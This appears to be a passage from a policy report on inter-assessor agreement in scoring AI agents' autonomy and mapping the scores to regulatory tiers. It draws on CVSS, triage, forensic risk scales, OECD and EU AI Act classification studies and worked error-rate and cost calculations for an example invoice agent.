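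The pass mark matters more for a minor weakness such as a web server that reveals its version number, which helps an attacker look up known flaws but does no damage by itself. An analyst who counts this as a small loss of confidentiality typically scores it 5.3, a fail, while one who sees no loss of confidentiality scores it 0, a pass. Most participants rated this weakness medium, but 9.2 per cent gave it no severity. One participant reported choosing "physical" as the attack route arbitrarily, to force a low score. An assessor who already has a tier in mind could work backwards through an agenticness rubric in the same way, and a reviewer could not tell from the completed form.

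Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 fell into a different severity band, and 68 per cent of these participants changed the band of at least one flaw. Two analysts are unlikely to agree more often than one analyst agrees with himself, so a good part of the disagreement does not come from differences between people.

Participants with more years of CVSS use gave no more correct answers than newer ones, and the few who had attended the official course did no better than those who hadn't. Those who looked at the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered seven test questions about it. Yet around 30 per cent had never read it, and the median assessment took five minutes. Wunder and colleagues mostly blame the questions themselves and guidance spread over three documents. Together, the personal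 factors they measured explain only about 12 per cent of the variation in correct answers.

The field deals with disagreement between scorers mainly by relying on a common reference. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US government, publishes a CVSS score for each listed flaw, and many companies use it. Sharing a score does not make it correct. Participants complained that the database does not follow the CVSS guidelines strictly, and Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 38 per cent of analysts' scores fell into a different severity band from the database's. About three quarters of the participants still considered CVSS useful, although most agreed that scores vary from person to person.

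A regulator could copy this arrangement by publishing one official score for each widely sold agent. It would not work for agents that companies set up for themselves, such as the invoice agent, because nobody outside the company has the evidence.

### Emergency triage

Many emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale applied as a short decision tree. The nurse judges whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, then whether the patient can safely wait, and then how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need. The level largely determines who sees a doctor first.

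*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* gave 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals the same 30 written cases. Alpha was 0.78 overall and between 0.78 and 0.84 within each hospital, so nurses at different hospitals agreed almost as well as colleagues at the same one. The physical therapy students agreed less well with outside experts. Similar nursing education across Switzerland may partly explain the agreement between hospitals.

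Unlike written cases, live patients do not give every nurse the same information. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* compared nurses with an expert physician at one hospital and found a weighted kappa of 0.701. It also cites a Boston hospital study in which researchers and triage nurses chose the same level for 77 per cent of patients and were one level apart for another 22 per cent.

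Emergency departments can accept disagreement on nearly one case in four because a triage level is provisional, but that rate would be hard to defend if each level carried fixed legal duties. A triage level lasts for hours, the nurse can change it if the patient gets worse, and a doctor will normally examine the patient. Mistakes also tend to become apparent later. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that checked the scale against later outcomes, such as admission to intensive care or death within a short time.

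Scoring an AI agent is somewhat like triage, since a nurse has to predict what a patient will need and an assessor has to predict what an agent would do if something blocked its task. The main differences are practice and stakes. A triage nurse may use the scale dozens of times in a shift, while an assessor might score a few dozen agents in a year. An upper-tier rating would also affect an agent's developer for much longer than a patient waits for care.

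### Risk scores and the side that hires the expert

Psychologists and psychiatrists score offenders on risk scales, and courts use the scores when they decide on detention or release. Studies of these scales usually measure agreement between scorers who have no stake in the result. But in court, the prosecution or the defence often hires the expert who does the scoring.

In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested whether forensic experts' risk scores depend on which side hires them. They had experts score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Experts who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers call this effect adversarial allegiance.

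*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that field studies show experts' scores leaning towards the side that retained them, but leave several explanations open, such as lawyers picking experts who already lean their way. Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides, so lawyers' choices cannot explain their result. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests some mechanisms for the bias, including a sense of belonging to a team and a tendency to dwell on evidence that fits the client's position.

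The profession has not settled on a remedy. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, it is unclear whether the findings have changed practice. Evaluators see bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and many suggest overcoming it through willpower and introspection.

A regulator could easily repeat the mistake of testing agreement under conditions that differ from practice. If developers will hire the assessors, a test in which the regulator pays them all may overstate agreement. To check for this, the test's organiser could give two groups of assessors identical evidence files and tell one group that the developer is the client and the other that the regulator is. The organiser should also check whether most disagreements favour the client, because raw agreement does not show their direction.

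The parallel is limited because many criteria on forensic scales concern a person's character or history, which assessors can interpret sympathetically. They have much less room to do so when checking whether a payment limit exists in the bank's software. Of the three properties, goal persistence would probably be the most open to sympathetic interpretation because it has competing meanings.

### Classifying AI systems by autonomy

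In 2022 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework for describing AI systems to policymakers. The framework imposes no legal duties. Governments can use it to build registers of AI systems, and British health bodies have adapted it to help choose which technologies to assess.

A think tank at Georgetown University had already tested early versions. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, recruited 361 people through an online task marketplace and collected 1,831 classifications of systems such as a missile defence system, an iceberg detector and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Each participant used one of four frameworks, assigned at random. All four included autonomy (how far the system acts without human involvement), which is close to directness of impact, and impact (here, how much harm or benefit the system could cause).

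Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65 per cent of participants chose the same level. With the best of the three short frameworks, participants classified impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for only two. With the longest framework, they classified autonomy consistently for one of seven systems, a program that predicts drug interactions. For that program, 76 per cent chose "medium", while the experts had chosen "low". Eleven US government officials also did the exercise. They were consistent on 57 per cent of the impact classifications and 29 per cent of the autonomy classifications.

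Even "consistent" is a modest standard. If 65 per cent of participants choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, two participants picked at random agree only 48 per cent of the time.

Participants did better when they could consult a one-page summary of the levels. Aiken also reports better results for autonomy when the levels had descriptive names ("perception", "decision" and "action") than when they were called "low", "medium" and "high". But the version with descriptive names also had shorter definitions and no level for "no autonomy". Participants did about as well on autonomy with a third version, which made the same two changes but used the vague names "minimal", "some" and "significant", so the shorter definitions may explain much of the improvement.

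The public trial of the OECD framework in June 2021 gave similar results. OECD (2022) reports that 151 respondents fully classified one of seven example systems. Average consistency, roughly the share of respondents who gave the most common answer, was 56 per cent for autonomy and 58 per cent for human involvement, each with three possible answers. Of the 24 criteria with a published figure, only data quality scored lower than autonomy. For the iceberg detector, a credit-scoring system and a shopping recommendation engine, no autonomy level received more than half the answers. Respondents clearly agreed only on AlphaGo Zero.

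The OECD concluded that respondents were more consistent about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general systems, such as voice assistants. Yet respondents disagreed about the credit-scoring system's autonomy, and so do the OECD's own documents. Its framework report rates the system's autonomy as low, while OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the presentation given at the launch that same month, rates it as medium with a "human on-the-loop", meaning a person who supervises and can step in. Either rating is defensible, because autonomy is low if a bank employee decides on every loan and higher if the software decides and an employee only watches. Respondents had to guess which arrangement the bank used.

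After the trial, the OECD rephrased several questions and marked criteria with inconsistent answers as usable only where objective and consistent information is available. It did not mark autonomy this way, perhaps because autonomy is too central to AI policy to be optional.

These tests provide little evidence about trained assessors. The respondents had a few sentences about each system and no calibration, so assessors with an evidence file should do better. However, about 700 of the more than 850 people who started the public survey did not finish it, and those who did may have been the ones who found the task easiest. Interim notes from OECD (2022) also record that participants abandoned a long framework far more often than one with only two dimensions.

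### The high-risk class in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of systems classed as high-risk have duties that include risk management, logging and human oversight, and may face large fines if they ignore them. The class depends mainly on what a system is for, such as selecting job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, so it does not measure agenticness. It is still the nearest existing example of a legal tier for AI.

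The German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies under drafts of the EU AI Act. In its *AI Act* (2023), 18 per cent were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40 per cent were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases concerned areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

This was a single team's review and does not measure agreement, but it suggests how much disagreement the drafts allowed. Forty per cent of 106 is about 42 systems. If two assessors each called half of those high-risk, independently of each other, they would differ on about 21, a fifth of the whole sample, even if they agreed on every clear case.

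Later work covers more systems but doesn't settle the question. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used language models to help classify the riskiest product from each of 628 German start-ups, and people then validated the results. This has the same weakness as the review of entries in the 2025 AI Agent Index. There appear to be no published figures on how often two people independently put the same system in the same class under the final Act.

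Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* that a decision tree helped people without legal training make classifications faster and more accurately. Participants also said it helped them justify decisions they had made intuitively. That may be a benefit, but the CVSS user who chose an answer to get the score he wanted was also justifying a decision he had already made.

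Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, observed 11 employees of a large industrial company using a similar tool and then collected data from another 67 who used it alone. Each employee classified one of their own systems, so the study cannot show whether two of them would have agreed, but it does show where they got stuck:

- Many were unsure whether their software was an "AI system" at all, or a "safety component", a term that the Act and the EU's machinery law define differently.
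- Several answered the questions about prohibited uses by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, although the questions asked about its intended use. This often led to the wrong class.
- Users struggled most with a question that depends on 20 other EU laws. It asks whether any of them requires an outside body to check the product.
- Those with broad or unfinished systems found classification harder than those whose system had one clear purpose.

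A confusion similar to the one about misuse can arise with agenticness, because one assessor may score what the invoice agent does and another what it could do if a supplier tricked it. The tool's designers responded to the confusion about misuse by asking users to write a small evidence file before classifying the system, describing its inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. Users consulted definitions and examples most often. Only about 9 per cent clicked for an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert very highly in the questionnaire afterwards.

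Many companies now rely on free online checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) lists tools from a non-profit organisation, consultancies, a public authority and an individual developer. Some ask a fixed list of questions, others choose each question based on the previous answer, and a few are chatbots. Two employees of one company could therefore answer different questions about the same system and get different classifications.

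In response, the European Commission has included anchors in its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for comment until July 2026. These anchors are practical examples of systems that do and do not belong in the high-risk class. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. Its judgments settle disputes, but they may take years, and AI products change in the meantime.

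### What goes with higher agreement

As in the studies of AI agents, people agreed most about facts they could look up or see. In the OECD trial, consistency was highest, at 85 per cent, on whether personal data identify people, compared with 56 per cent on autonomy. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into categories. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements involving AI-specific risks, where they had to use their own expertise. On the CVSS question about other people's involvement, participants agreed more when the victim had to click a link than when the victim only had to open a page.

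Using fewer levels improves agreement less than the raw figures suggest. Average consistency was 75 per cent for the nine OECD criteria with two possible answers and 61 per cent for the fourteen with three. But if respondents were spread evenly over the options, the most common answer would get 50 per cent with two options and 33 per cent with three. Relative to those baselines, the two-answer criteria got about 50 per cent of the way to perfect consistency and the three-answer criteria about 42 per cent, a small difference. Answers to CVSS's Scope question, which has only two options, were close to random, while nurses agreed well using the five-level triage scale. A regulator who merges two levels of a vague rubric will get a higher agreement figure, but developers near the remaining cut-off will hardly benefit.

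Feedback on errors probably improves agreement too, though these cases can't prove it. The triage scale has the highest agreement of those described here, and nurses and hospitals can find out what became of their patients, while a CVSS analyst may never learn that an answer was wrong. But nurses also get far more practice than anyone classifying AI systems, and the effects of practice and feedback are hard to separate.

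Feedback on agenticness scores would have to come from what agents do after assessors score them. If an assessor records that the invoice agent cannot pay anyone more than 1,000 euros without approval, the company's payment records will show within months whether that is true. Feedback on goal persistence would be much slower, because something has to block the agent's work and somebody has to keep the logs. For underspecification, the records would show which decisions the agent made, but assessors could still disagree about how much freedom those decisions involved.

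## Turning scores into a legal tier

An agenticness score has no legal effect until a law or a contract attaches duties to it. As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have attached duties to a graded score, though some governments already sort AI systems by autonomy. Private frameworks turn scores into tiers by formula, so assessors can calculate how a disagreement about one property affects the tier.

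### Autonomy in current law

The EU's AI Act covers systems designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", a definition that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems (2026) repeat. The definition includes no scale, and the legal duties attached to a system do not grow with its autonomy. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains, so the invoice agent would probably not be high-risk however independently it paid suppliers. The Act also has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission notes that the law does not define the term and that the general rules cover agents.

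Autonomy can matter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra risk-management duties. It can also designate a model below that threshold after an overall assessment. Recital 111 lists the criteria for this assessment, including the model's level of autonomy, its number of users and the tools it can access, and the Commission's page on agents adds that autonomy can be decisive. However, this rule applies to models rather than whole systems, and it has no levels on which two assessors could agree or disagree.

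Kazakhstan comes closer. Its AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY (2025), and Article 17 of *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025) defines three classes of autonomy. At low autonomy, a person always makes the final choice. At medium autonomy, the system decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision. At high autonomy, correction is "completely excluded or technically impossible". The article leaves the special rules for highly autonomous systems to other laws. It makes owners responsible for assigning a separate risk class, but doesn't specify who assigns the autonomy class.

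Assessors would already disagree about the invoice agent under this law. A person decides on each large invoice, which points to low autonomy. The agent decides on the small ones, and its class depends on whether anybody can cancel a payment after it leaves the bank. An assessor who thinks of asking the supplier for a refund would choose medium, and one who considers a completed transfer final would choose high.

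Lawyers are already arguing about the wording, even where both sides agree on the facts. An analysis published by Chambers, which produces guides to the legal profession, describes online shops that may classify their recommendation feeds as low-autonomy because the shopper makes the final click. The analysis calls this a fundamental error because it reads the "person" as someone on the owner's side, and no employee can check a feed that the software assembles in milliseconds.

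Three Chinese authorities took a different approach in the guidelines on AI agents they issued in May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported the guidelines, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translated them. They distinguish decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone. Because these categories apply to decisions rather than whole systems, the invoice agent can need authorisation for large payments but not small ones, without anyone having to average the two. The regulatory tiers depend instead on the setting and its potential impact. Agents in sensitive sectors face filing, testing and recalls, while office and entertainment agents rely mostly on self-assessment.

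The law firm Ashurst reports that Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several regulators coordinate their work, has set out a five-level spectrum from "tool" to "autonomous actor". The levels carry no duties. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the forum stresses that a firm's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agent is. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator took the same position in October 2026, when it also opened a call for evidence towards a statutory code on agents. The trade publication Forkast (2026) knows of no country with a comprehensive statute on AI agents.

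### How one wrong score changes the tier

Private frameworks have gone further than legislators. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions and offers the method to regulators as well as companies. Autonomy, action authority (what the agent may do), blast radius (how many people a failure would reach) and reversibility are close to directness of impact. "Persistence" in ARC means memory, not pursuing a goal, and no dimension measures underspecification.

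A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, and so does the highest of five autonomy levels, at which the user only observes. Companies with an agent in that tier should expect outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and perhaps a board vote before deployment. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes into the middle tier. The lowest tier requires a 1 on all twelve dimensions.

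Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say separates the low tier from the middle one at 1.5. The average never affects the result, because any score above 1 already rules out the lowest tier, and an agent with twelve 1s averages 1. ARC therefore assigns tiers by the highest score, apart from its separate check on autonomy levels. None of the seven illustrative profiles in the paper falls in the lowest tier, not even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept.

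A maximum rule is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an agent's true score is 2 on all twelve dimensions, so that it belongs in the middle tier. An assessor wrongly gives a 3 on each dimension 5 per cent of the time, independently. The chance of no mistake at all is 0.95¹² = 0.54, so 46 per cent of assessors put the agent in the top tier. Two assessors choose the same tier with probability

0.46² + 0.54² ≈ 0.50.

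Assessors would give the same score on any one dimension about 90 per cent of the time but agree on the tier only half the time. To bring wrong top-tier placements down to 10 per cent, they would have to make the scoring errors that cause them on fewer than one dimension in a hundred.

Mistakes on different dimensions may not be independent, because several of the dimensions overlap. An assessor who misunderstands how an agent connects to outside systems may get system reach, blast radius and data egress wrong together. The more the mistakes cluster, the fewer agents they affect. If every mistake fell on the same agents, only 5 per cent would land in the wrong tier. The true share is probably between that and the figure calculated by assuming independence.

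Scoring errors are a bigger problem for systems made up of several agents, because Liu and colleagues give such a system the highest tier of any agent in it. If a system has three agents that all belong in the middle tier, 84 per cent of assessors would place it in the top one. Two assessors would then agree 73 per cent of the time, more often than for a single agent, but only because both would usually be wrong.

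ARC's own example of a transaction agent shows how such a dispute could start. The profile covers agents that execute purchases and payments, but Liu and colleagues give it a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", and place it in the middle tier. The rubric describes a 3 as "full transaction execution authority". A second assessor could reasonably give the profile a 3, which alone would move it to the top tier. An assessor might also give the invoice agent a 2, on the grounds that a 1,000-euro limit means its authority isn't "full". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users' interpretations can differ and lead to different results.

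### Maximum, average and majority

The rule that combines the scores is a policy choice. It determines which agents are borderline and which mistake becomes common.

When scores are averaged, one wrong score changes an agent's result very little, by a twelfth of a point in ARC's case. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) uses a weighted average of four dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3, and proposes mandatory controls from 2.5 upwards. It gives some examples ranges instead of single scores. With equal weights, a content pipeline in that paper averages anywhere from 2.0 to 2.5, so whether the controls apply depends on which scores in the ranges are used. Each institution also sets its own weights, so two banks could agree on every score and have different duties. A trading agent that learns by trial and error scores exactly 2.5 at the low end of its range with equal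 weights, but 2.4 if a bank puts 40 per cent of the weight on reversibility and splits the rest evenly.

A majority rule puts an agent in the top tier if most of its scores are 3. The table compares the rules for three agents scored on twelve dimensions, with an intermediate rule in the second column. Assessors mistake a 2 for a 3, or the reverse, in 5 per cent of cases.

| True scores | Any 3 | Two or more 3s | Average of at least 2.5 | Seven or more 3s |
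|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 2s | 46% | 12% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| One 3, eleven 2s | 97% | 41% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Six 3s, six 2s | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 80% | 20% |

*Share of assessors who would put each agent in the top tier*

Every rule has its own borderline agents, and assessors disagree mostly about those. The maximum rule tends to produce false alarms, while averages and majorities tend to produce misses and can lead assessors to agree closely on a tier that no regulator would want. ARC's profile for physical systems, which include self-driving cars and surgical robots, has four scores of 3 and an average of 1.92. Under either of the rules in the two right-hand columns, assessors would agree almost perfectly that it does not belong in the top tier. None of the seven profiles would reach that tier under either rule.

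*Recursive Governance* caps the score for an agent's tools at 8.0 points, and the middle tier starts at 15.2, so an assessor who miscounts a harmless agent's tools cannot move it into a higher tier. One of the simulated agents has 60 read-only tools and still ends in the lowest tier. The drawback is that dangerous tools could not raise an agent's tier by themselves either.

Liu and colleagues defend the maximum rule on the principle that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". Their example is a decision-support system that handles regulated data and averages 1.42, so an averaging rule would hide its one high-risk score. They anticipate the objection that the rule is too strict, citing voice technology that made British health service clinics more efficient despite its high-risk features. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build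 safeguards, and that stricter governance leads to better innovation in the long run.

The principle is persuasive when a property really is high-risk, but it does not justify a top-tier classification based on a 3 that an assessor gave by mistake. Under a maximum rule, each extra property adds another chance of such a mistake. At the same 5 per cent error rate, 14 per cent of assessors would put a middle-tier agent in the top tier if they scored three properties, compared with 46 per cent if they scored twelve. A regulator who accepts the principle could score fewer properties and verify every 3 before it affects the tier.

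### Checking and correcting a tier

A second assessor is the most direct check, and the regulator has to decide how to combine the two results. Under ARC's rule and the same 5 per cent error rate, the options compare like this:

| Procedure | Agent with twelve true 2s, wrongly in the top tier | Agent with one true 3, missed |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 46% | 3% |
| Two assessors, who must both give a 3 on the same dimension | 3% | 9% |
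| Three assessors, majority on each dimension | 8% | 1% |

Requiring two matching 3s removes nearly all the false alarms but triples the misses. Using three assessors reduces both kinds of error. The third only has to score the dimensions on which the first two differ, but about 70 per cent of agents would have at least one.

To save money, the regulator could double-score only the agents near a cut-off. In the market of 80 clear cases and 20 borderline ones, double-scoring every agent would reveal about ten disagreements on the tier. Double-scoring only the borderline 20 would reveal eight of them for a fifth of the work. But the regulator only knows which agents are borderline from the first assessor's scores. If that assessor scores an agent two points too low, it looks like a clear case and nobody checks it. A few random checks well below the cut-off would help find these errors.

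A buffer zone is a band of scores around the cut-off with its own duties. In an averaging system it might run from 2.4 to 2.6, although the content pipeline, with its half-point range, would need a much wider one. A maximum rule has no natural band, but the regulator could put systems with a single 3 in the buffer and those with two or more in the top tier. Then 34 per cent of assessors would put the agent with twelve true 2s in the buffer, and 12 per cent would put it in the top tier. The buffer's duties could concern only the dimension with the 3, such as data protection for the decision-support system. A buffer creates two cut-offs in place of one, and assessors will disagree at both, but each disagreement will make less difference to the developer's duties.

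In adjudication, a third person or a panel reads both assessors' reasons and decides. This is more useful than another score because the adjudicator can find that the rubric is at fault. For example, somebody in authority would have to decide whether the "person" in the Kazakh law can be a shopper. The regulator should publish these decisions with reasons, or each adjudicator will develop private rules.

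Developers will also want to appeal. Under Recital 111, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can make a reasoned request, and the Commission may then decide to reassess it. Appeals correct only scores that are too high, because a developer whose agent scored too low has no reason to complain. Successful appeals may also lead assessors to score low to avoid trouble. A regulator can counter this by re-scoring a random sample from the lower tier every year.

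Developers could use published agreement figures to judge how reliable a score is. If assessors agree on "middle" only half the time, a developer with that score has a fair argument for a second assessment. The figures should cover the tier as well as each property. Publishing how strict each assessment firm is would be riskier, because developers could use the list to pick a lenient one. The regulator should probably keep that list private and assign the assessors.

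In a proficiency test, every accredited firm scores the same evidence files without knowing the reference answers. A test with few files often misjudges firms. Suppose a firm passes if it puts at most one of 20 agents in the wrong tier. A good firm, which errs on 5 per cent of agents, would pass 74 per cent of the time, and a poor one, which errs on 15 per cent, would pass 18 per cent of the time. Because one such test would fail about a quarter of good firms, the regulator should combine several rounds before it withdraws a firm's accreditation. Firms may also take more care over a file they recognise as a test. The regulator can hide test files among ordinary work, as with the old cases used to detect drift, only if it also hands out the ordinary work.

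### Graded scores or a few observable facts

These remedies are expensive, and a regulator could avoid some of them by basing the duty on a few facts that anyone can check. For the invoice agent, these might be whether it can send money without a person seeing the amount and recipient, and whether the bank caps the daily total. A developer could then work out its duties in an afternoon without hiring an assessor. The presumption in Article 51 works this way for models, since it depends on one number that the developer can estimate before anyone evaluates the model.

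The DRCF (2026) reports that companies building agents did not want a blunt label of "agentic" or "not agentic". They wanted regulators to look at what a system does and how much autonomy it has, and to fit the duties to the context. Their objection is fair, because a yes-or-no test treats an agent that pays for office coffee like one that pays for a factory, and it invites developers to design around it. If the test were whether an agent has a spending cap, for example, a company could pass by setting a cap of ten million euros a day. The regulator would then have to name an amount, and probably different amounts for different companies, and would end up with levels again.

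Factual criteria also become outdated. According to Recital 111, officials will have to adjust the training threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Yes-or-no questions can be hard to answer too, such as whether a product contains a "safety component". The EU's legislators rewrote that definition in July 2026 because, as they explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old wording was not clear enough for providers to classify their own systems. The argument about Kazakh shopping feeds is also over a yes-or-no question.

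Still, a badly worded factual test is easier to fix than a badly worded scale. The legislators could decide that the new definition excludes software meant only for convenience or efficiency, and anyone can apply that decision to the next product. Graded labels tend to leave a choice between adjacent levels. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* puts software that automates expense claims, which is similar to the invoice agent, at the "assistant or operator" levels of the British spectrum. That is reasonable in a description, but it doesn't settle whether a rule that starts at "operator" covers the software.

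One compromise, suggested by the EU's approach to models, is to let a few facts create a presumption that the duty applies. Graded scores could then move a system in or out when the developer or the regulator contests the result, so most systems would never need an expensive panel. This would work well for directness of impact, which depends on approvals and limits that leave records, but less well for goal persistence. A regulator can look up whether an agent has a time limit or a maximum number of turns, but not how it behaves when something blocks its task, so a purely factual test would miss some persistent agents.

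### How much agreement the invoice agent needs

The usual thresholds for kappa and alpha don't reflect the consequences of mistakes. A security scan that uses a CVSS score as a pass mark, or a level like those in AgentStripes, which changed with the evidence, may need much more or much less agreement than a research paper does. A regulator can use those consequences to work out how much agreement to require. The figures below are invented.

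Suppose a duty applies to systems that score level 3 or higher for directness of impact, as an invoice agent without a daily cap does. The company must then have an accountant approve every small payment and pay for an outside test each year. With 4,800 small payments a year at two minutes each, approval takes 160 hours, or 8,000 euros at 50 euros an hour. The test costs 7,000 euros, bringing the total to 15,000 euros a year.

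The harm to prevent is fraud. Without a cap, a fraudster could get 500 false invoices of 900 euros paid before anybody notices, a loss of 450,000 euros. If the chance of this is one in ten each year, the expected loss is 45,000 euros. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the duty prevents all of that loss, and that with a cap the losses are negligible even without the duty.

A capped agent in the upper tier wastes 15,000 euros a year. An uncapped agent in the lower tier saves the 15,000 but exposes the company to 45,000, a net cost of 30,000. If 30 of every 100 such agents have no cap, and assessors make both mistakes at the same rate, the average cost per agent and year is

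error rate × (0.7 × 15,000 + 0.3 × 30,000) = error rate × 19,500 euros.

If a score is valid for three years, that comes to 58,500 euros times the error rate. The alternative is to have two people assess every agent, with a third to break ties. Each assessment costs 2,000 euros.

| Error rate of one assessor | How often two assessors agree on the tier | Cost of errors, one assessor | Cost of errors, with second and third | Saving | Extra assessment cost |
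|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 5,850 | 1,638 | 4,212 | 2,360 |
| 4.2% | 92% | 2,457 | 301 | 2,156 | 2,161 |
| 3% | 94% | 1,755 | 155 | 1,600 | 2,116 |

The break-even point is about 92 per cent agreement. Above that, one assessor is enough, and below it the regulator should pay for the extra ones. The break-even point rises with the expected loss, and is about 96 per cent if the chance of fraud is one in five. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected loss is only 9,000 euros, which is less than the duty costs, so no level of agreement would justify the duty for this agent.

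The balance point of 92 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.81. This is close to the 0.80 that Caban proposes for legal compliance, but the match is a coincidence. If only 5 in 100 agents had no cap, with everything else the same, the balance point would be about 89 per cent agreement, or a kappa of 0.42. A regulator who insisted on 0.80 in that case would spend more on precision than it is worth. The calculation assumes that assessors make mistakes independently. If they share a misreading, they will agree more often than you would expect from their error rate, and a third assessor who shares it will not help.

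If the evidence file doesn't show whether a cap exists, the rule for missing evidence should decide the case, and a company that does not produce the bank's record of the limit should go in the upper tier. On the same costs alone, the lower tier would be slightly better. The duty is worth imposing if the chance that there is no cap, multiplied by 45,000, exceeds 15,000, which means a chance above one third, and only 30 in every 100 agents are uncapped. But choosing the lower tier on that basis would reward companies for not producing evidence.
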